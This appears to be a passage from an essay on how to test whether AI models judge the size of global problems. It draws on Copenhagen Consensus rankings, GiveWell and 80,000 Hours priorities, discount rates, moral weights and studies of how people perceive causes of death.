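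GiveWell already uses AI to help write its public grant pages and is testing it for following new research. It may also use AI to examine studies, quickly estimate cost-effectiveness and supplement staff forecasts about grants. Discussing the experiment on the EA Forum, GiveWell's representative expected a preliminary AI critique to be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026. In March 2026, The Unjournal (2026) was developing a dashboard that uses AI-generated scores to suggest which research its experts might evaluate. A model could then influence which questions the experts consider, even if they answer them without its help.

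The six critiques that were new to GiveWell's staff show how this could affect a later test. One was that better housing might explain part of the fall in malaria that researchers attribute to bed nets. GiveWell plans to review whether it allows enough for such changes. If it lowers its estimate for bed nets for this reason, a tester might give a model credit for predicting the decision, even though the idea came from a language model in 2025.

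Advice from a model can still improve the experts' judgments. Lippert and colleagues found that university participants made more accurate forecasts when they could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4. GiveWell's AI system found studies on syphilis that GiveWell's researchers hadn't yet examined. A researcher who reads such a study and weighs it herself gains evidence, much as she would if a colleague had recommended it. But her improved judgment is no longer independent of the model, which is a problem for anyone using it to test the model.

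A small amount of influence can produce considerable agreement. Suppose an expert's own scores for a set of problems are unrelated to the model's and vary by the same amount. She then takes a weighted average of the two, giving weight *w* to the model. The correlation between her final scores and the model's is

*w* / √((1 − *w*)² + *w*²)

This is 0.39 with a weight of 0.3 and 0.71 with equal weights. Testing a different company's model wouldn't necessarily help. Kauk's 241 models gave far more similar estimates of the risk from AI than human researchers did, so an expert who consulted ChatGPT might also move closer to Claude's judgments.

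The tester could measure the influence by randomly assigning some panels to work with a chatbot and others to work without one. If a model's agreement was 0.7 with the first group and 0.4 with the second, 0.4 would be the better estimate of independent agreement. It would probably still be too high, because the experts in the second group would have read articles and reports that others had written with AI. Josef Brüderl, a professor at LMU Munich quoted in taz, fears a similar feedback loop in social science, in which results from simulated data are used to generate more simulated data.

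Private judgments made before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 avoid nearly all of this circularity. The experts could not have asked a chatbot for its opinion. Foundations may still hold scored applications or internal rankings from those years. A tester would have to give the model the facts as they stood at the time, and check that neither the scores nor the resulting grants had become public. Even then, a model might guess which applications succeeded from what it knows about the organisations that later grew.

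## If a model matched judgments it had never seen, would it be tracking magnitude?

Suppose a model agrees closely with several expert panels that kept their rankings sealed until after the test, and no panellist had consulted a chatbot. The model can't have copied its answers. But the agreement wouldn't show that the model tracks magnitude unless the panels ranked problems by how much harm each one does, and the experts discussed so far rank by priority instead.

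A proposal's rank can differ greatly from the size of the problem it addresses. In 2008 the Copenhagen panel ranked better cooking stoves 23rd out of 30 proposals. Lomborg wrote in a column for Project Syndicate that smoke from solid fuel burned on poor stoves kills 1.5 million people a year, and that stoves for half the people affected would cost $2.3 billion. Vitamin A and zinc for undernourished children came first. Reaching 80 percent of the roughly 140 million children who needed them would cost about $60 million a year, and the economic gains would eventually exceed $1 billion a year. The vitamins ranked so high largely because they are cheap, so their rank is little evidence of whether vitamin deficiency does more harm than smoke.

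A model could even do well on priority without tracking scale. On a logarithmic scale, priority is the sum of scale, solvability and neglectedness. If the three were unrelated and varied equally from problem to problem, scale alone would correlate with priority at 1/√3, or about 0.58, while solvability and neglectedness together would correlate with it at √(2/3), or about 0.82. Real problems may vary more in scale than in the other two, which would raise the correlation for scale alone. But neglectedness also varies widely. Climate change receives more than 3,000 times as much money as factory farming, according to the figures in 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*.

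### What is a harm in the next century worth?

Even a panel that tried to rank problems purely by size would have to decide how much each kind of harm counts. The Copenhagen economists openly disagreed about this when they considered climate change. William Cline, who wrote the climate paper for the 2004 round, counted damage over three hundred years and discounted it at only 1.5 percent a year. Robert Mendelsohn, who wrote one of the critical replies, and Thomas Schelling, who sat on the panel, objected mainly to that rate. Mendelsohn called Cline's case for it circular because it amounted to rejecting a high rate on the grounds that it would make the damage look small. Cline replied that economists' habit of using high rates was no reason to use one here.

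The discount rate can reverse a ranking. Suppose one programme returns 20 dollars per dollar after five years, and another returns 400 dollars per dollar after a hundred. At 1.5 percent, the slow programme is worth almost five times as much as the fast one. At the 8 percent that the project used in 2023, the fast one is worth about 75 times as much.

Part of the disagreement is factual. Economists discount future income partly because they expect people to be richer, and they could be wrong about growth. Mendelsohn also thought Cline overestimated the damage by neglecting how people would adapt, which is a dispute about magnitude. But no observation could settle whether a death in 2100 matters less than a death today just because it comes later. A model's judgments about climate might therefore differ from the panel's even if its science were perfect, because it gave the future the same weight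 as Cline did.

The 2008 panel ranked cuts in carbon emissions last. Lomborg explained that spending $800 billion on them over a century would reduce warming by only 0.2 degrees and bring $685 billion in benefits, or about 86 cents per dollar. Kåre Fog, a Danish biologist and critic of Lomborg, objected that the project had discounted the benefits of these cuts at a higher rate than those of the other proposals. Gary Yohe, who co-wrote the project's main climate paper, accused Lomborg of "deliberate distortion of our conclusions". Yohe and Lomborg later settled their differences in a joint statement, in which they attributed the "failure" of the emissions plan to faulty design.

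If the plan was badly designed, its last-place ranking doesn't reflect the size of the problem. Lomborg wrote that the world shouldn't ignore climate change and that research into low-carbon energy, which the panel ranked 14th, was a better response.

Jeffrey Sachs objected to the whole 2004 exercise because he considered its framework inappropriate and biased, and thought it had failed to assemble experts who could credibly speak for their fields on such a range of subjects. In his 2008 column, Lomborg defended the method, saying it put every challenge on an equal footing and ignored media hype. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the economists followed fashion, but it doesn't answer Sachs's objection to the framework, because applying the same discount rate to every proposal still counts against problems whose worst harms come late.

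### Whose lives count?

80,000 Hours gives great weight to future generations. Its guide to ranking problems compares a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone. Two people could agree on every fact about both wars and still disagree about how much worse the second is. For someone who counts only people alive today, it is about 1 percent worse. For someone who also counts the million generations that could follow (one per century for 100 million years, in the guide's deliberately simplified figures), it is vastly worse.

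Other parts of the 80,000 Hours ranking depend on a forecast. 80,000 Hours says that if it set aside both future generations and animals but still expected transformative AI by 2030, AI and biological risks would plausibly remain its top issues, because they also threaten people alive now. A model that put global health first might therefore differ from 80,000 Hours in its forecasts as well as its values, and only the difference in forecasts would be a factual disagreement.

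Changing GiveWell's moral weights can also reverse a ranking without any change in the facts. Suppose one programme prevents the death of a one-year-old for 5,000 dollars, and another doubles a person's consumption for a year for 50 dollars. With GiveWell's value of 127 for the child's life, the first programme ranks higher, at 0.025 units of good per dollar against 0.020. If GiveWell valued the life at less than 100, the second would rank higher. The Copenhagen project's 2023 round tied the value of preventing a death to income, so that value rose from 98,700 dollars in 2020 to 212,000 in 2030 as expected incomes grew. By this measure, saving a life in 2030 does more than twice as much good as saving one in 2020.

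### A changed world or a changed opinion?

If experts tracked magnitude, their rankings would change when the problems changed. HIV prevention ranked first in 2004, when the economists estimated that 27 billion dollars could prevent nearly 30 million infections by 2010, or about 900 dollars each. In 2008 it ranked 19th, and Lomborg's column says the panel rated it lower "because of subsequent progress". Such progress would be a change in the world, but not necessarily in the size of the problem. There might have been fewer infections left to prevent, which would make the problem smaller. Or donors might have already paid for the cheapest prevention, so that each further infection would cost more to prevent. That would lower the priority of HIV prevention even if just as many people were still at risk.

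The panel's membership, the proposals and the supporting papers had also changed, as the rankings of the same subjects in different rounds suggest.

| Subject | 2004 (17 ranked) | 2008 (30 ranked) | 2012 (30 ranked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | Prevention 1st | Prevention 19th | Vaccine research 14th |
| Micronutrients | 2nd | 1st and 3rd | 1st |
| Freer trade | 3rd | 2nd | Not ranked |
| Malaria | 4th | 12th | 2nd |
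| Climate change | Carbon taxes and Kyoto Protocol 15th to 17th | Energy research 14th, emission cuts 30th | Research into cooling the planet 12th, green energy research 17th |

The longer list in 2008 doesn't fully explain why HIV prevention fell, because freer trade and malaria control, which had ranked below it in 2004, both overtook it. But changes in the disease can't easily explain malaria control's own movement. It fell eight places in four years and rose ten in the next four, while the proposal changed from a general programme of prevention and treatment to a subsidy for one kind of drug. The organisers dropped freer trade in 2012 because they decided that it needed political decisions rather than investment, not because the possible gains from trade had vanished.

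80,000 Hours gave more detailed reasons when it moved climate change down its list in October 2024. Estimated annual climate finance had nearly doubled, from 640 billion dollars to 1.265 trillion, and the warming that current policies implied for 2100 had fallen from about 3.9 degrees in 2014 to 2.7. The extra money made the problem less neglected, and the lower projection made it smaller than people had feared. In the same revision, factory farming moved up because 80,000 Hours had changed its view of farmed animals' lives, although the lives themselves had not changed. It cited new research on how intensely the animals might suffer, along with a good deal of moral reasoning.

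A tester can use this difference by giving a model the infection rates, costs and budgets for 2004 and then for 2008, with the years removed. If Lomborg's explanation is right, the model should rank HIV prevention lower the second time. If the ranking stays the same, either the model has missed something or the panel's opinion changed more than conditions did.

### The same problems on three lists

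| Problem | Copenhagen Consensus | GiveWell | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 2nd of 30 in 2012 | Nets and preventive medicine are among its top programmes | Part of global health, 8th of 9 |
| Climate change | From 14th to 30th in 2008, depending on the proposal | Not among its top programmes | 9th of 9 |
| AI risk | Not among the ten challenges of 2012 | Not among its top programmes | 1st |

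The disagreement over malaria is about how it compares with other problems, not how well malaria programmes work. 80,000 Hours accepts GiveWell's finding that some charities can save a child's life for about 3,000 dollars, and estimates that a year's work at a charity like Malaria Consortium might improve health as much as 300 years in a typical healthcare job in a rich country. It still ranks global health eighth because it thinks work on the problems above it could do even more good.

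Both 80,000 Hours and the 2008 panel rank climate change low, but for nearly opposite reasons. The economists discounted harms far in the future. 80,000 Hours cares a great deal about the far future, but thinks climate change is well funded and puts the chance that it directly causes human extinction below one in a million. A model that also ranked climate change low could have followed either line of reasoning, or had a poor grasp of climate change.

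### How well can anyone agree with unreliable experts?

Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how well even a perfect judge could score. Suppose two comparable panels rank the same problems independently and their rankings correlate at 0.6. The simplest explanation is that each panel's judgment combines a quantity they share with errors of its own. On that assumption, 60 percent of the variation in each panel's judgments comes from the shared quantity, and a judge who knew that quantity perfectly would correlate with either panel at

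√0.6 ≈ 0.77

A model that scored 0.62 would therefore be doing better than its score suggests, since 0.62 / 0.77 gives a correlation of about 0.80 with the shared quantity. A score of 0.95 on a list of 30 problems would suggest a leak, because the model would have to reproduce the panel's errors to agree that closely.

The Copenhagen rounds can be used to estimate the ceiling for real panels. Eleven proposals appeared in similar form in 2008 and 2012: micronutrients, childhood immunisation, deworming, heart attack drugs, malaria, tuberculosis, low-carbon energy research, wells, payments for school attendance, hospital surgery and tobacco taxes. Their order in the two rounds has a Spearman correlation of 0.78, which would put the ceiling at about 0.88. This estimate is rough because the later panel could read the earlier ranking, which would raise the correlation, and real changes between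 the rounds would lower it.

Individual experts can be much less reliable. The Unjournal's evaluators correlated at only 0.13 on how relevant a paper was to global priorities, so a perfect judge would correlate with any one of them at about 0.36. Averaging helps, because errors partly cancel. If *k* experts correlate with each other at *r*, the average of their ratings correlates with the average of another *k* such experts at

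*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.13, a tester would need about ten experts per panel to bring this to 0.60 and raise the ceiling to 0.77.

The quantity the panels share may not be magnitude, no matter how reliable the panels are. If every panel discounts the future at 5 percent and ignores animals, all their judgments reflect those choices, and adding more panels of the same kind won't remove their effect.

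### Counting deaths instead

For some problems, a tester can compare the model's answers with records of what happened instead of expert judgments. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) tested people this way in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They asked participants how often Americans died from 41 causes, such as tornadoes, diabetes and homicide, and compared the answers with official statistics. Participants overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also seemed to exaggerate the frequency of dramatic causes relative to quiet ones that were about as common. Telling them to avoid these biases didn't help.

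The researchers suspected that news coverage distorts people's sense of what is dangerous. In the local newspaper they examined, homicide appeared 9.6 times as often as suicide and took up 15 times as much space, although it killed 23 percent fewer people. Later writers often cited the study as proof of this distortion.

In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) checked this with the original 1978 data and two later studies in Germany and Switzerland. The media in all three countries gave dramatic deaths too much attention and undramatic ones too little. But people's estimates showed that pattern reliably only in the 1978 data, and when all three studies were combined, the evidence was against it. Pachur suggests that people judge more by the deaths they know of among friends, family and acquaintances than by the news. A language model has no acquaintances and learns about deaths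 from text, though that text includes mortality tables as well as crime reports.

News coverage is still far out of proportion to deaths. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56 percent of the deaths and 7 percent of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people that year, the ratio was more than 18,000. The three outlets differed little despite their different politics.

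Nobody appears to have repeated the 1978 study with language models, though there is some related evidence. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that people seldom describe ordinary events, so text contains too few likely events and too many unlikely ones. It suggests that this made it harder for models of the time to tell the two apart. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested models for eight biases, including availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The models gave biased answers in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases, and those with more than 32 billion parameters were less biased in some comparisons. But these figures cover all eight biases, so they don't show whether a model would overestimate how common homicide is.

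The test would be easy to repeat. The tester would ask the model which of two causes is the bigger problem, without mentioning deaths, and in a separate conversation ask how many people each one kills. A current model would probably get most of the death counts right because it was trained on the tables. Using those counts isn't circular in the way that copying an expert list is, because the tables record the deaths themselves. It matters more whether the model uses the numbers when nobody asks for them. In the January 2026 test of donor questions, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had data on farmed animals but hardly mentioned farms until the testers asked about them.

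To check whether the model's ranking follows news coverage, the tester can predict the model's ranks from deaths and coverage together and see how much coverage adds. This is better than subtracting each cause's death rank from its news rank and from its model rank, then correlating the two differences. Both differences contain the same death ranks, so they would correlate at about 0.5 even if the news, the deaths and the model's order were all unrelated.

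Deaths are a crude measure of harm because they count a child and a ninety-year-old equally and leave out illnesses that don't kill. Measures of disease burden, which add up years of life lost and years lived in poor health, come closer to what most people mean by the size of a health problem. But they require a value judgment about how bad a year with one condition is compared with a year with another, such as clubfoot and blindness.

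Later trials can test a model's grasp of solvability, but not of magnitude. A tester can ask a model which of several treatments will prevent the most ill health per dollar and compare its answers with later results, much as Vivalt did for economics experiments. The differences between treatments can be large. In one set of health treatments that 80,000 Hours describes, the best were about 10 times as cost-effective as the average and 60 times as cost-effective as the median. Researchers later found mistakes that had exaggerated the top result, but the same treatments still led after the correction.

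### Problems without a record

Records of past deaths are least useful for the problems that 80,000 Hours considers most pressing. It ranks war between great powers above global health because the worst case could kill billions of people, even though war looks like the smaller problem judging by past deaths. Wars and political famines killed an average of two million people a year in the twentieth century, by its figures, while annual deaths from diarrhoea have fallen by three million over five decades.

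We can't infer much about how likely a disaster is from the fact that it hasn't happened. If nothing has happened in *n* years and the yearly risk has been constant, the 95 percent upper limit on that risk is roughly 3/*n*. Eighty years without a nuclear war between great powers would therefore be compatible with a yearly risk anywhere from close to zero to nearly 4 percent. If such a war killed a billion people, the expected toll would be anywhere from almost nothing to about 37 million deaths a year, more than three times the number from cheaply preventable illness in poorer countries. There is no comparable series of years to count for AI systems that seize power.

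Some of the harm from climate change is on record, but most of it lies in the future. The World Health Organization projected 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, while the Climate Vulnerable Forum projected 3.4 million a year by 2100 if warming continues unabated. Much of the gap comes from the different dates and assumptions, and a model that gave either figure would be repeating a forecast.

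No record contains moral weights either. Farms hold about 24 billion chickens at any time, according to 80,000 Hours. If a year of a chicken's suffering counts for a thousandth of a year of a person's, that is equivalent to 24 million people suffering all year round, or 24,000 if it counts for a millionth.

A tester can keep such questions separate by stating the values in the prompt. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours concluded in 2016 that work on AI risk was over a thousand times more promising than work on health in poor countries, and offered a quiz in which users could vary the assumptions. A tester could vary a model's assumptions in the same way. The model should rank factory farming last if it is told to ignore animals, and should use the number of chickens to decide the ranking if it is told to count a chicken's year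 as a thousandth of a person's.
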